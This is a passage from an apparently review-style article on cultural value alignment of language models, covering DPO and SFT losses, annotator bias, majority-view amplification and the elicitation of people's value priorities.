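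These changes go beyond wording, because the models chose different traits when given a choice. But many of the traits describe manner, and the paper stresses that training changed manner more than content. When asked where to buy steroids, models with several different personas all declined, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues did not compare the DPO stage with and without its SFT term, and because another SFT stage followed, the result cannot be credited to the combined loss alone.

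Most work on cultural values keeps contrastive preference losses and SFT separate. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) treats SFT, DPO and another preference method as alternatives, and *PLURAL* (2026) uses DPO to train models on preferences derived from survey data. *CoCoA* (2026) uses two contrastive losses without an SFT term. One makes the model favour a local name or custom when the text contains a cultural cue, and the other keeps its preferences balanced when there is no cue. Because both losses affect the same parameters, the method also penalises drift in the neutral cases.

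### Whose values the pairs record

A preference dataset records the judgements of the people or models that labelled it. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), such labels inevitably encode the annotators' cultural backgrounds. The paper cites an evaluation in which five GPT models expressed values that resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, regardless of the cultural context in the prompt. The evaluation doesn't prove that annotators caused this, since the models' pretraining text may have a similar bias.

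When annotators disagree, training tends to exaggerate the majority's position. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the models' answers matched the majority group's more often than that group's share of the training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the model gave the Democratic answer on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either party. The effect was strong both for SFT alone and for the training sequences ending in DPO.

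In the experiment, DPO and SFT each exaggerated the majority view when used separately, so there is little reason to expect a combined loss to avoid this. The earlier case of 100 annotators suggests the same result for DPO, but it also suggests that a strong SFT term would protect minority views. SFT exaggerated the majority even when the researchers used the model's full answer probabilities instead of only its top answer. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the proportions in the data.

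A second problem is that a preference doesn't reveal its reason, even if the group of annotators is perfectly balanced. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore which values they put first in a concrete situation and how an assistant should respond. People with different priorities could arrive at similar answers. Two people might both prefer the advice to care for an elderly parent at home, one out of duty and the other to save money. A pair labelled with that preference would not show how either would answer if home care became expensive.

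General questionnaires were only a weak guide to these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Estimates of a culture's values also shifted when Yao and colleagues used only some of its demographic groups. They recommend explicitly asking people for their priorities. A combined loss could use the stated priorities if people wrote or revised the chosen response to reflect them, and if the rejected response differed from the chosen one mainly in that respect.

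Where people disagree for good reasons, a single default answer may be the wrong goal. The Swiss researchers had their model answer for each party separately, then had GPT-4o combine the answers into an overview. This keeps minority positions visible as long as the dataset identifies who holds them, but most preference datasets record only which response people preferred.
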